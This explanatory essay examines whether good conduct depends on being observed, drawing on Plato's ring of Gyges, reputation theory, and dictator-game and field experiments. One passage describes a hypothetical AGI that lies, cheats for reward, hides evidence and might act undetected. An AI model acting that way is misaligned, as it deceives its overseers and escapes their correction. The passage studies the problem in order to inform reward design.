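# Do approval seekers behave well only when observed?

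## What does it mean to behave well only when observed?

People often behave better in company than alone, and philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about how much good conduct depends on the presence of others. The classic statement of the problem is in Plato's *The Republic*, a dialogue of about 360 BC. Glaucon, one of the speakers, tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who serves the king of Lydia. An earthquake opens the ground where Gyges is grazing his flock. He climbs down, takes a gold ring from a corpse's finger, and later discovers that turning it inward on his hand makes him invisible. He arranges to go to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

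Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man, and argues that the two would soon act alike, stealing from the market, entering any house they liked, and killing or freeing whomever they chose. He says people most want to do wrong without being punished and most fear being wronged without being able to take revenge, and that law is a compromise between the two. He treats even praise of honest people as part of this compromise. Onlookers would privately think a man an idiot if he had the ring and never used it, but they would praise him to each other's faces for fear of becoming victims themselves.

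Glaucon does not believe any of this. He wants Socrates to refute it, and Socrates spends much of the rest of Plato's dialogue arguing that the just person is happier than the unjust one. That argument addresses whether justice is worth having. What people would actually do with the ring is a separate, factual question, which is roughly how much generosity, honesty and rule-keeping remain when nobody can find out. Researchers can partly answer it by measuring the public–private gap, the difference between how someone behaves when seen and when unseen.

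The ring makes a thief invisible, so he escapes both legal punishment and his neighbours' contempt. A man who steals while wearing it may have feared only prison. Many experiments on the wish for approval therefore study acts that no law requires, such as giving money to a stranger.

Glaucon also proposes a harsher test. A just man who seems just receives honours and rewards, so nobody can tell whether he cares about justice or about the honours. Glaucon therefore asks his listeners to imagine the best of men having the worst of reputations, "to the hour of death", beside a thoroughly unjust man whom everyone admires. Unlike the wearer of the ring, the slandered man is still observed, but he gets only blame from those who observe him.

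### Three explanations of good conduct

A walker who carries her litter home from an empty beach may be managing her reputation, since someone could still come along and see her. People who manage their reputations act well in order to be thought well of, and therefore only as far as others might find out.

She may instead be responding to an imagined audience, meaning other people, real or fictional, whose reaction she pictures while alone. Perhaps she thinks of the face her sister would make. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes (2026) observes that people can care how they would look to a cartoon character, or to Jesus.

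Or she may have an internalised norm, a rule she follows for its own sake without expecting anyone to know. A 2023 review, *How we learn social norms*, describes internalisation as following a norm from one's own motive rather than because of surveillance or sanctions, and adds that people who have internalised a norm keep to it even when those around them do not. Another 2023 paper, *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology*, describes following the norm as a goal in itself, whatever else the person gains or loses by it. The same paper notes the drawback that such norms are very hard to change and make behaviour less flexible.

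Social psychologists have long drawn similar distinctions. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, revisits a model from half a century earlier that separates compliance, identification and internalisation. People comply to gain a reward or a good reception, identify when they act to maintain a relationship with a person or group that matters to them, and internalise when the behaviour fits their own values. Identification is not quite the same as picturing an audience, but both are intermediate cases in which other people matter without having to be present.

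The three explanations come apart only when the conditions change:

| | Nobody is watching, but discovery is possible | The person is certain of being unseen | Being unseen lasts for years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation management | Good conduct weakens as discovery becomes less likely | It stops, except where it pays for other reasons | It does not return |
| Imagined audience | Little change | Little change at first | It may fade, if the picture needs real approval to refresh it |
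| Internalised norm | No change | No change | No change, even if the rule has lost its use |

A person who behaves well when alone may still be protecting a reputation. Suppose a man could pocket $10, with one chance in a hundred of being caught, and would pay $2,000 to avoid the disgrace. The expected cost of the theft is $20, so he leaves the money alone purely to protect his name. His honesty is evidence against reputation management only if he is certain that nobody will find out, and few situations in ordinary life offer that certainty. Habit also makes his motive harder to identify, since a person who has spent decades guarding a reputation may go on behaving well for a while out of routine.

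Certainty that nobody will find out, then, can expose someone who is managing their reputation, but it does much less to separate someone with an imagined audience from someone with an internalised norm. The walker who knows her sister will never hear of the litter can still picture her sister's face and wince. Both explanations predict that she carries the litter home, so her doing so favours neither, and the same holds for any single good act that nobody saw. Asking her may not help much either, if the picture is so faint or habitual that she hardly notices it.

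Outward behaviour is generally a poor guide to motive. In *Human and nonhuman norms*, Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024) distinguish a pattern in a group's behaviour, such as queuing at a bus stop, from the thoughts and motives of the people who produce it. They suggest that conduct with a reputational motive should vary with whether third parties are watching, while conduct with an intrinsic motive should persist without an audience. This is a sensible test, but it can't distinguish someone who has internalised the norm from someone who imagines an audience, because both would behave well when alone.

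To separate those two, a researcher would have to change the audience the person imagines, or wait to see whether the behavior lasts. If the walker moves to a town where her new friends find tidiness ridiculous, and she starts dropping litter on empty beaches, she was probably behaving for an imagined audience all along. Byrnes presents the disagreement about the effect of time as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist holds that pride in one's virtues can sustain a person for a while, but that in the long run it needs occasional real experiences of winning approval or getting caught. The optimist doubts that the need is so strict. Glaucon's slandered man does not settle the matter, because a man whom the whole city despises may still picture a god, or a later generation, who knows the truth about him.

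The question has practical importance for Byrnes, who studies a hypothetical brain-like AGI, an artificial general intelligence that learns by algorithms like those of the human brain. Such a system would have a reward function, which scores what happens as good or bad and so shapes what the system comes to want. In his scenario, programmers have already built a version that lies and cheats for reward and hides the evidence, and they want to know what reward function to write instead. One candidate is Approval Reward, his name for a proposed innate human reward that makes it feel good when people we like or admire think well of us. An AGI far more capable than the people around it might be able to act undetected, much like the wearer of Gyges's ring, and Byrnes reports going back and forth for a long time on whether it would still behave well.

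### Degrees of being seen

Observability is the extent to which others can learn who acted and what that person did. This definition follows *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018), a review of 117 papers on helping and giving. An act is anonymous if others learn of it but not who did it, and private if they don't learn of it at all. The ring of Gyges mostly provides anonymity, since the stallholder still finds his goods missing but doesn't know who took them. People who know about an anonymous act can still look for whoever did it, and in a group of four there are few suspects.

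Experimenters use the word "anonymous" more loosely, often when participants cannot identify one another but the experimenter has a list of who did what. Bradley and colleagues sort the methods in their review by what other people learn. With overt observability, others learn the person's identity and behaviour, as when every player's name, photograph and contribution are shown on a screen to the whole group. With pseudo-observability, others see the behaviour next to a participant number, so they can follow a player from round to round without knowing the player's face, age or sex. With perceived observability, the third category, no information passes to anyone, as when there is a picture of a pair of eyes on the wall.

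Being watched, believing that one is watched and seeing a cue of watching are different things. A shopper under a hidden camera is watched without knowing it, while a shopper under a dummy camera wrongly believes that someone is watching. A shopper who passes a poster of staring eyes knows that the poster cannot see. People managing their reputations should respond to what they believe, so the dummy camera should affect their behavior and the hidden one should not. If the poster has any effect, it must work in another way, perhaps by triggering an automatic reaction to eyes or by reminding shoppers of people whose opinion matters to them.

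### Two games and how to read their results

Much of the evidence comes from games played for real money. In the dictator game, one person decides how to divide a sum with another, who has no say. For example, Anna receives $10 and may give any part of it to Ben. If she gives him $3, she keeps $7 and the game ends. A player who cares only about money gives nothing, so economists read any gift as a sign of some other motive. It is harder to tell which motive. Anna may be following a rule of fairness, or she may feel sympathy for Ben, which can lead people to give even without a rule or an audience. She may also be giving what she thinks the experimenter wants her to give.

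The public goods game sets private gain against the interest of a group, usually of four. For example, each player might start with $10 and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. If everyone contributes everything, the pot grows from $40 to $80 and each player leaves with $20. If one player contributes nothing, the pot grows from $30 to $60 and everyone receives $15, so that player leaves with $25. Each dollar contributed yields two dollars for the group but returns only 50 cents to the contributor. Bradley and colleagues expected observation to matter more here than in two-person games, because the audience is larger and a reputation within a group is worth more.

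Studies of these games usually report their results as one of two numbers. The standardised difference, d, is the gap between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If unobserved players give $3 on average, with a standard deviation of $2, then a d of 0.1 means that observed players give $3.20 on average. The correlation coefficient, r, measures how well one variable predicts another, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. Funder and Ozer (2019) note in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* that either number can be converted into the other with simple algebra. For two groups of equal size, r = d/√(d² + 4), so when d is small, r is about half of d. An r of 0.1 is therefore about twice as large an effect as a d of 0.1, and in the example it would mean that observed players give about 40 cents more than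 unobserved players.

Funder and Ozer also recommend a way to picture a correlation. If half of a group of 100 observed and 100 unobserved people are generous, the number of generous people in the observed group is 50 + 100r/2. When r is 0.1, 55 of the observed people are generous, compared with 45 of the unobserved. When d is 0.1, the numbers are about 52.5 and 47.5, a difference too small for anyone in the room to notice.

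For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.11 between taking antihistamines and relief from a runny nose, and one of 0.14 between taking drugs such as ibuprofen and relief from pain. Small effects can also add up. In major league baseball, batting skill correlates at only about 0.06 with the result of a single turn at bat, but over about 550 turns a season, that skill separates successful players from unsuccessful ones. The effect of being seen might also add up, because people act in front of others many times a day, unless they get used to being watched.

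The same paper warns that small effects are easy to get wrong. A sample of 400 people is barely large enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from zero, and a correlation of 0.05 needs about 1,500. A minor flaw in the procedure may be enough to produce either correlation. Averages can also mislead. An average increase of 40 cents per person could mean that everyone gave slightly more, or that one player in ten gave $4 more and the rest gave the same amount as before.

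When used to compare observed with unobserved people, the effect sizes r and d measure the difference between public and private behavior. They don't measure how well people behave in private. Suppose one group gives an average of 30 cents unobserved and 50 cents observed, and another gives $4.80 unobserved and $5 observed. If individuals vary equally in both groups, the effect size is the same, but only the first group resembles the people in Glaucon's story.

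## How much better do people behave when others can see them?

People behave somewhat better on average when others can see them, but the difference varies widely between settings. Bradley and colleagues combined results for 788,164 people and found an average correlation of 0.141 (95% confidence interval 0.106 to 0.175) between being observed and acting to benefit others, for example by giving money, donating blood or voting. In the way of illustrating correlations that Funder and Ozer recommend, 57 of 100 observed people would be generous, compared with 43 of 100 unobserved people. In the earlier dictator game example, observed players would give about $3.57, compared with $3 for unobserved players.

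The studies' results vary far more than chance would explain. The true effect appears to vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.18, which is larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, being seen makes people behave worse in roughly one setting in five. People also differ in how they respond to being observed. Kim, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Social observation differentially affects prosocial learning of selfish and prosocial people*, note that in several recent experiments, strongly prosocial people did not respond to it.

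A review like this can overestimate an effect if researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Chance affects small studies most, so if only the successful ones are published, the small studies in a review will show larger effects than the big ones. Bradley and colleagues looked for this pattern with a plot, a regression test and a procedure that estimates missing results, and found no sign of it. They also asked 61 researchers for unpublished data. When they recalculated the average leaving out one study at a time, it stayed between 0.135 and 0.144. These checks are reassuring, but tests for publication bias work poorly when studies differ as much as these do.

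### Which audiences matter most

Bradley and colleagues also compared types of study:

| Type of study | Average r | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Others learn the person's identity and behaviour | 0.172 | 60 |
| Others see the behaviour beside a participant number | 0.167 | 20 |
| People only feel watched | 0.100 | 49 |
| The observer is an onlooker with no part in the experiment | 0.352 | 12 |
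| The observer is the experimenter | 0.200 | 12 |
| The observers are fellow participants | 0.154 | 45 |
| The decision can affect how others treat the person later | 0.248 | 24 |
| The decision has no such consequences | 0.119 | 110 |
| Repeated play | 0.269 | 25 |
| A single decision | 0.106 | 94 |
| Laboratory | 0.170 | 99 |
| Field or online | 0.077 | 35 |

The differences between the first three averages could be due to chance. The third includes studies of pictures of eyes, whose effect is disputed.

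The largest effect came from onlookers who had no part in the game. Based on theories of reputation, Bradley and colleagues had expected it to come from fellow participants, who can reward or punish what they see. In one study, the onlookers stood directly behind people playing a public goods game. Bradley and colleagues suggest that such close scrutiny may matter in itself, or that players may wonder what would happen if they met the onlooker outside the laboratory. The first explanation would fit a wish for approval that doesn't depend on expecting anything in return. The estimate for onlookers is imprecise because it is based on only 12 effects, and its confidence interval runs from 0.225 to 0.478.

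Reputation theory predicts the larger effects found for repeated play and for decisions with consequences, since a good reputation is more useful to someone who will need it later. But the categories overlap. When Bradley and colleagues analysed the significant factors together, only repeated play still predicted a larger effect, so it is unclear how much the others matter independently.

Outside the laboratory, the average effect is less than half as large: about 54 in 100 people are generous when observed, compared with 46 in 100 when not. Bradley and colleagues point out that experimenters have tighter control in a laboratory. Elsewhere, people may not notice that they are being watched, or may throw away the letter that tells them.

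### How a good reputation can repay its cost

Helping a stranger costs something, and the stranger may never return the favour. Indirect reciprocity offers a way to recover the cost: third parties hear of the good deed and help the person who did it. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (2005) give a condition for this to work, which they first derived in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998). If helping costs the giver c and brings the recipient a benefit b, and q is the probability of knowing another person's reputation, then cooperation needs

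q > c/b.

Suppose a helper loses 1 and the person helped gains 4. Then q must be above 25% for helping to be the better choice. Imagine a town where residents help everyone except those they know to be selfish, and where each resident has one chance a week to give help and one to receive it. A resident who helps loses 1 and receives 4, a net gain of 3. A resident who never helps loses nothing and still receives 4 from anyone who hasn't heard about him, so he gains 4 × (1 − q) on average. If one neighbour in ten knows his reputation, he gains 3.6 a week and does better than the helper. If half of them know it, he gains only 2 and would do better to help. The two gain the same amount when q is 25%. If a helper lost 3 instead of 1, q would have to be above 75%.

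Nowak and Sigmund conclude that indirect reciprocity has no chance in a population where most encounters are anonymous. In the model, a person also has no reason to help when he is sure it will stay secret, although evolution may have made people kind by default, even when nobody will find out.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation. In the simplest version of the model, image scoring, a person's score rises each time they help and falls each time they refuse, even if they refuse to help a known cheat. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* describes later models in which cooperation under image scoring becomes unstable once people sometimes fail to help by mistake. Cooperation is more robust when observers excuse a refusal to help someone with a bad reputation, but observers then need to know the recipient's history as well.

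People seem to use the cruder rule, image scoring, anyway. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, describes an experiment in which his team planted a player who never gave anything. Other players penalised those who refused to help this player almost as often as image scoring predicts. Someone who acts well for reputation may therefore help even when refusing would be justified, because onlookers would see the refusal but not the reason for it.

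Milinski and his colleagues tested whether people invest in reputation only where it can benefit them. They gave each student two pseudonyms. Students used one in both a public goods game and a second game, where players decided whether to give money to one another. They used the other only in the public goods game, so nobody in the second game could hold those contributions for or against them. Twenty groups of six played under both names, half starting with one and half with the other. The students contributed much more under the name that carried over to the second game. Their real identities stayed hidden, so the difference shows that they adjusted their generosity to what a good reputation could earn them. However, Nowak and Sigmund cite several experiments in which players gave even though they knew nobody would hear about it.

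### Shame and honour in a classroom

When people act under their real names, they may later meet those who saw what they did. *Shame and honour drive cooperation* (Jacquet, Hauert and colleagues, 2011) studied 180 first-year science students in Vancouver, in groups of six from the same class. Each student received $12 and chose in each of 12 rounds whether to put $1 into a common pool or keep it. A public screen showed every contribution beside the student's pseudonym.

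In ten groups, the students knew that after round 10 the two who had given least would have to come to the front and write their real names under the words "I donated least". In ten others, they knew that the two who had given most would sign under "I donated most". In the remaining ten, everyone stayed anonymous. The exposure had no effect on anyone's earnings.

The anonymous groups gave an average of $22.10 over the first ten rounds, when full cooperation would have produced $60 per group. The groups facing shame gave $33.80, or 53% more, and those competing for honour gave $32.60, or 48% more. The anonymous students gave about two thirds as much as those who faced exposure, but this is an imperfect measure of private generosity because their classmates could still follow each pseudonym on the screen.

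In the last round, after the naming, honoured students gave 55 cents on average and shamed students gave 15 cents, while students in these groups who had stayed anonymous gave about 33 cents. Jacquet and colleagues suggest that the honoured students felt obliged to live up to their new reputation. The shamed students may have felt that they had no reputation left to protect. But the experimenters had chosen whom to honour and whom to shame by how much they gave earlier, so some of this gap would probably have appeared without the naming.

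### Letters to Michigan voters

Voting is a useful test of the wish for approval because a single vote almost never decides an election. In the standard model, a citizen votes if pB + D > C, where p is the chance that the vote is decisive, B is the benefit of the preferred candidate winning, D is the benefit of voting in itself and C is the time and effort voting takes. Since p is tiny, the decision depends almost entirely on D and C. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008) divides D into the satisfaction of doing one's duty and a social benefit that grows with the chance that others learn whether one voted. Gerber, Green and Larimer allow that publicity may weaken the sense of duty, as rewards sometimes weaken students' interest in their work.

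Before Michigan's primary election of August 2006, they sent one of four letters to about 80,000 households, chosen at random from a sample of 180,002. All four letters encouraged people to vote, with increasing degrees of surveillance:

- The first was only a reminder that voting is a civic duty.
- In the second, researchers told the household that they would study its turnout from public records.
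- The third listed which members of the household had voted in the past and suggested that an updated list would follow after the election.
- The fourth also listed the neighbours' records, and suggested that the neighbours would receive the update too.

In Michigan, turnout was substantially higher among people who received the third or fourth letter. The fourth raised it by more than 8 percentage points, according to Campaigns & Elections' *I Know What You Did Last Election*. Gerber and colleagues put that at about ten times the effect of ordinary campaign mail, and as much as a visit from a canvasser. Such pressure could have backfired. Gerber and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people littered more after being told "don't litter", and more still after "don't you dare litter".

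Only 17.7% of registered voters statewide took part in that primary, so 8 points is a large change. Expressed as a correlation, though, it is only about 0.08 to 0.10, close to the average that Bradley and colleagues found outside the laboratory. An effect of this size can matter a great deal in an election even though most people do what they would have done anyway.

The fourth letter threatened to expose recipients, but it also told them how often their neighbours voted, and they may have wanted to do the same. Many disliked the letter. J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States* reports that many of the households phoned to ask to be taken off the mailing list. The experiment doesn't show how many people would vote if nobody could ever find out, because turnout was public record even for households that got no letter.

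### A sign-up sheet beside the mailboxes

In *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment*, Yoeli and colleagues (2014) varied whether neighbours in California could identify one another. They worked with an electricity company that wanted customers to let it turn down their air conditioners remotely when demand threatened to cause a blackout. Each volunteer puts up with some discomfort, while everyone on the grid benefits, as in a public goods game.

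Residents of 15 homeowners' associations received a letter about the scheme and could join by signing a sheet in a shared area, usually beside the mailboxes. On some sheets they had to write their name and unit number, and on others only a code that their neighbours could not trace. The percentages who signed up were:

| Residents | Code only | Name and unit number |
|---|---|---|
| All those whose letter presented the scheme as a public good | 3.0% | 8.8% |
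| In apartment buildings | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| In row houses and individual homes | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| A further group whose letter left out the public-good wording | 6.1% | 8.6% |

Letting neighbours see the names of people who signed up nearly tripled participation. The company's earlier offer of $25 to anyone who joined had raised sign-ups by only about 0.9 of a percentage point. If payments work in proportion to their size, the company would have had to offer $174 to match the effect of using names. The tripling corresponds to a correlation (r) of only about 0.12, because more than nine in ten residents declined even when names were visible.

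Names had a clear effect among apartment dwellers and owners, but not among people in separate houses or renters. Yoeli and colleagues took this as evidence that reputation mattered, since apartment dwellers meet their neighbours more often and owners expect to stay longer. These groups also differ in other ways, but the pattern held when they controlled for ethnicity, past electricity use and missed payments.

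Their last comparison is less convincing. They argue that neighbours will think badly of someone for staying out only if those neighbours see the scheme as a public good, and the effect of names was smaller when the letter did not appeal to the public good. But about the same share of residents signed up by name with either letter, 8.8% and 8.6%. The difference comes almost entirely from the sign-up rate with codes, which was twice as high without the public-good appeal. The statistical evidence that the wording changed the effect of names is also weak (p = 0.098).

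Observers can only enforce standards that they hold themselves. Yoeli and colleagues mention an American laboratory experiment in which letting people see one another's contributions to a public good led them to contribute a lot. Visibility had no such effect in the same experiment among students in Romania, who did not punish one another for contributing little. About 80% of the studies that Bradley and colleagues reviewed come from Western industrialised countries, so their average may not apply elsewhere.

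### When an audience makes people behave worse

*Virtue Discounting* reports experiments with 8,969 people in which participants judged someone who did good in public to be less virtuous than someone who did the same in private. A person who wants admiration may therefore have a reason to give privately, or not to give while others are watching. Bradley and colleagues cite a study of charitable giving in Morocco as a case in which being observed reduced prosocial behaviour.

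People may also treat a good deed that others have seen as permission to behave less well later. Psychologists call behaving less well after a good deed moral licensing. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The standardised licensing effect was 0.65 when others observed the participants and 0.13 when nobody did. After a correction for publication bias, the figures were 0.51 and −0.01, so unobserved participants showed essentially no licensing. Rotella and colleagues attribute the effect to concern for what others think, because a feeling of having done enough should produce licensing in private too. Experiments that measure a single good act may therefore overstate the benefit of being watched, because they don't measure how people behave afterwards.

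An audience can also encourage people to act hastily to appear virtuous. In *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking*, participants chose whether to punish and whether to look into the matter first. When others could see whether they punished, they punished more often, and more of them punished without looking. When others could also see whether they had looked, more of them looked.

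## How much generosity remains when no one can know who gave?

In a standard dictator game, the players never learn each other's names, yet most dictators give something. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined 41,433 individual decisions. The average dictator gave away 28.35% of the money, and 17% gave half, according to a summary in *Moral hypocrisy in economic games* (Caviola and Faulmüller, 2014). *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* (Zhang and Ortmann, 2014) re-analysed Engel's data and confirmed his results, except one about games where the dictator may also take money.

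These dictators were anonymous, but their decisions were not private, so they might have wanted to look decent to the recipient or the experimenter. To test this, researchers have concealed more and more of the decision and measured how much people still give.

### Envelopes and a cardboard box

Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, suspected that the experimenter was an important audience. A student might give in the hope of being invited to more paid experiments, or to avoid looking greedy. So they designed a double-blind procedure, in which not even the experimenter can link a decision to a person.

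Fifteen people sat in room A and fourteen in room B, each paid $5 for turning up. One person in room A became the monitor and earned another $10. The monitor called the other fourteen to the back of the room one at a time and handed each a plain, opaque envelope. Twelve of the envelopes held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper. Each person opened their envelope inside a large cardboard box, pocketed any ten of the twenty pieces of paper and sealed the rest inside the envelope. Someone who wanted to give $2 pocketed eight bills and two slips, leaving two bills and eight slips. Every envelope therefore came back equally thick. Each person dropped their envelope into a second box and left. The monitor carried that box to room B, opened the envelopes, recorded their contents on a sheet without names, and gave each person there the contents of one.

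The remaining two envelopes each held twenty blank slips and no money. Because of these envelopes, even if every dictator with money kept all of it, the experimenter could not tell whether someone who returned only blank slips had kept the money or had none to give.

Hoffman and her colleagues ran three sessions with 36 dictators, who had money to divide. Two thirds of them gave nothing, 84% gave $1 or less, and four gave $3 or more. Hoffman and her colleagues compared these results with a $10 game from *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994), in which the experimenter could see each decision. In that game, 21% gave nothing and 20% gave half.

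Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, later set the averages from these games side by side:

| Game with $10 to divide | Could the experimenter identify givers? | Dictators | Mean gift | Median gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forsythe and colleagues | Yes | 24 | $2.33 | $2.50 |
| Hoffman and colleagues, presented as a sale | Yes | 24 | $2.67 | $3.00 |
| The same sale, with sellers who earned their role in a quiz | Yes | 24 | $1.25 | $1.00 |
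| Double blind, without the monitor and the blank envelopes | Only if everyone kept everything | 41 | $1.05 | $0 |
| Double blind, full procedure | No | 36 | $0.92 | $0 |

In the sale versions, the dictator was a seller who set a price the buyer had to accept. A price of $8 gave the seller $8 and the buyer $2.

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people share mainly because they want others to think well of them. They predicted that gifts kept secret even from family and close friends would be rare. Their average of 92 cents overstates what the typical dictator gave, because three of the 36 dictators gave $19 of the roughly $33 total. Two of them gave $5 and one gave $9. Without the person who gave $9, the mean would be about 69 cents.

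### Secrecy or wording?

The double-blind experiment differed from that of Forsythe and colleagues in wording as well as secrecy. Forsythe and colleagues' instructions described the money as "provisionally allocated" to each pair, which may have suggested that the recipient already owned part of it. The double-blind instructions did not include this phrase. Secrecy also does not easily explain the quiz winners' results in the table. The experimenter could identify them, yet they gave only $1.25 on average, and the evidence that they gave more than the double-blind dictators is weak (p = 0.09).

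Hoffman, McCabe and Smith answered part of this objection in 1996 with a series of games that gradually reduced secrecy. EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games* describes the four conditions. The first was the full double-blind procedure, and the second dropped the monitor and the blank envelopes. In the third, the experimenter opened each envelope at a desk and recorded who had given what. In the fourth, dictators wrote their decision on a form and the experimenter paid them face to face. Gifts rose as secrecy fell, as predicted, but most of the differences between individual conditions could be due to chance.

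Bolton, Katok and Zwick found that secrecy did not reduce giving. In one version of their game, students at Penn State chose one of six cards, each showing a division of $10, and the experimenter then came round to pay them. In another, they put cash for the recipient into an unmarked box, dropped the box into a bin by the door and left. About 56% gave nothing even when the experimenter knew their choice, and giving was slightly higher when the choice was hidden. The researchers suggest that wording explains why laboratories disagree. They had told all their participants that they were playing a "game", which may create less sense of obligation than saying that money has been allocated to a pair.

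Another experiment, published in 2012, avoided the wording problem by changing only whether the experimenter could identify participants. It found no significant effect in any of three games common in this research.

However, Bradley and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.200 in studies where the observer was the experimenter. If gifts vary as much as they did in the games in the table, this corresponds to a difference of about 67 cents, roughly half the gap between Forsythe's dictators and those in the full double-blind procedure. Bolton and his colleagues had only 27 dictators in their card version, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size.

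It is fairly clear that most people in double-blind games give little or nothing, but much less clear that secrecy is the reason. I think the evidence best supports a modest effect from the experimenter knowing who gave, with wording and a sense of entitlement explaining much of the rest.

### Hiding a choice behind a die

A person playing the dictator may doubt that the envelopes keep their choice anonymous. Franzen and Pointner (2012) therefore used the randomised response technique in *Anonymity in the dictator game revisited*. Survey researchers developed this technique for embarrassing questions. Chance sometimes determines a person's response, so nobody can infer from it what that person wanted to do.

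Suppose 60 dictators each roll a die in private. Those who roll one to four divide the money as they like, those who roll a five must give half, and those who roll a six must keep everything. About 40 people will choose freely, ten will have to give and ten will have to keep the money. If 16 envelopes come back with money inside, the analyst can estimate that ten gifts were compulsory and six were voluntary, which means about 15% of the 40 free choosers gave something. But even an analyst who knew who had returned each envelope could not tell whether an empty one came from a selfish person or from someone who had rolled a six.

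This protection makes the results less precise, since the number of fives and sixes varies by chance. Researchers can adjust the balance between protection and precision. In a related game, where a second player could reject the division, Franzen and Pointner used a die and envelopes containing notes marked "yes" or "no". They set what they called the signal strength at 33% for one group and 67% for another by making either two or four of the die's numbers count.

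In two dictator game experiments with 290 participants in total, Franzen and Pointner found that the technique reduced giving to negligible amounts compared with the standard double-blind procedure. This fits their initial suspicion that dictators give in order to appear fair to the recipient and the experimenter, which would mean that some people in ordinary double-blind games still feel watched. But if a die roll can require someone to keep all the money, keeping it may start to seem normal, so the technique could reduce giving by changing what people think is expected of them as well as by hiding what they did.

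### Keeping the recipient from finding out

Even when nobody can identify the giver, a recipient who opens an empty envelope may conclude that someone decided to give nothing. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested whether dictators care about this. As Caviola and Faulmüller describe the experiments, dictators first decided how to divide $10. Before carrying out the decision, the experimenter offered to let them leave with $9 instead, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never learn about the game. In two experiments, 28% and 43% of dictators took the offer.

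Neither greed nor generosity easily explains their choice to leave. A dictator who wanted only money could keep all $10, and one who was content with $9 could give the other dollar to the recipient. Leaving makes sense for someone who cares what the recipient knows. He may dislike being thought selfish, even by a stranger who doesn't know who he is, or he may want to spare the stranger disappointment. Some of those who left had first planned to split the money equally, so they were willing to give up $5 as long as the recipient was going to hear about it.

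But the experimenter had suggested leaving, and people may have taken that as a hint. In *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game*, Winking (2014) designed a version in which participants had to discover the way out themselves. He recruited people online to divide $1 in five-cent steps and analysed the decisions of 383 of them. All were anonymous, and he varied only what the recipient would learn. When he kept a gift secret, the recipient received it as an unexplained bonus on top of the fee for a survey.

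| What the recipient learned | Mean gift | Gave nothing | Gave 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision, whatever it was | 19.3 cents | 49% | 5% |
| Nothing | 13.5 cents | 57% | 5% |
| Only a decision to give nothing | 19.3 cents | 34% | 16% |
| Only a gift | 18.3 cents | 57% | 1% |

In the third group, any gift, even five cents, kept the recipient from hearing about the game. Compared with the first group, fewer people gave nothing and more gave exactly five cents, and both differences were statistically significant. Winking takes this as evidence that shame led some people who would otherwise have kept everything to give a little so that the recipient would not find out.

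If shame also produced the larger gifts, many givers should have given nothing once they could do so without the recipient knowing. The share who gave nothing did rise from 49% to 57% in both groups where a refusal stayed secret, but this could be due to chance. Winking also tested whether people gave to gain prestige, in which case they should give less when their generosity goes unseen. Among those who gave anything, the average gift fell from 37.8 cents to 31.4 cents when the recipient learned nothing, but this could also be due to chance. Shame led some people to give five cents, but there is little evidence that it led others to give fifty.

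The overall drop from 19.3 to 13.5 cents is uncertain too, because individual gifts varied so much that the true drop could be anywhere from roughly nothing to about 12 cents. Winking also points out that his private conditions were not completely private, since participants knew a researcher would record their decisions.

### What share of the gift survives?

A rough calculation shows what these results would imply if one took them at face value. It starts from the average gift in Forsythe's game, moves to the two double-blind games, and then applies the proportional drop that Winking found when the recipient learned nothing:

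| What is hidden | Mean gift out of $10 | Share of the previous gift | Share of the original gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The giver's name, from the recipient only | $2.33 | – | 100% |
| The giver's name, from the experimenter too | $1.05 | 45% | 45% |
| The same, with a monitor and blank envelopes | $0.92 | 88% | 39% |
| The existence of the game, from the recipient | $0.64 (assumed) | 70% | 28% |

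The last row is hypothetical, because nobody in these studies played under all of these conditions. It assumes that keeping the recipient uninformed removes the same proportion of a gift after the other measures as before them. This may make the estimate too low, because people who give only to avoid looking greedy may already have stopped once the experimenter could not identify them, leaving fewer to stop at the next step. But if Franzen and Pointner are right, using a die would bring the 92 cents close to zero without deceiving the recipient.

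The share of giving that survives anonymity depends heavily on the baseline. Gifts under Hoffman's full double-blind procedure were 34% of the $2.67 that her sellers gave, but 74% of the $1.25 that her quiz winners gave. Bolton detected no drop in giving when he hid the giver's identity from the experimenter. Giving has further to fall if a study's instructions make the recipient seem entitled to a share, and less far if the dictators think they have earned the money. Studies also differ in how well they convince people that nobody can find out who gave.

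Chance also accounts for some of the disagreement. With only 24 dictators in one game and 36 in the other, the true figure behind the 39% could plausibly lie between about 20% and 70%. The 88% in the third row is also weak evidence that the monitor and blank envelopes made a difference, since the results of two identical games of this size could easily differ by 13 cents.

### When dictators can take as well as give

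All these figures reflect generosity only if gifts measure it. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, cast doubt on this assumption without changing who could see what. He gave every player $5 and every dictator a further $5. One group of dictators could pass on any part of the extra $5. In this ordinary version, 71% gave something and the mean gift was $1.33.

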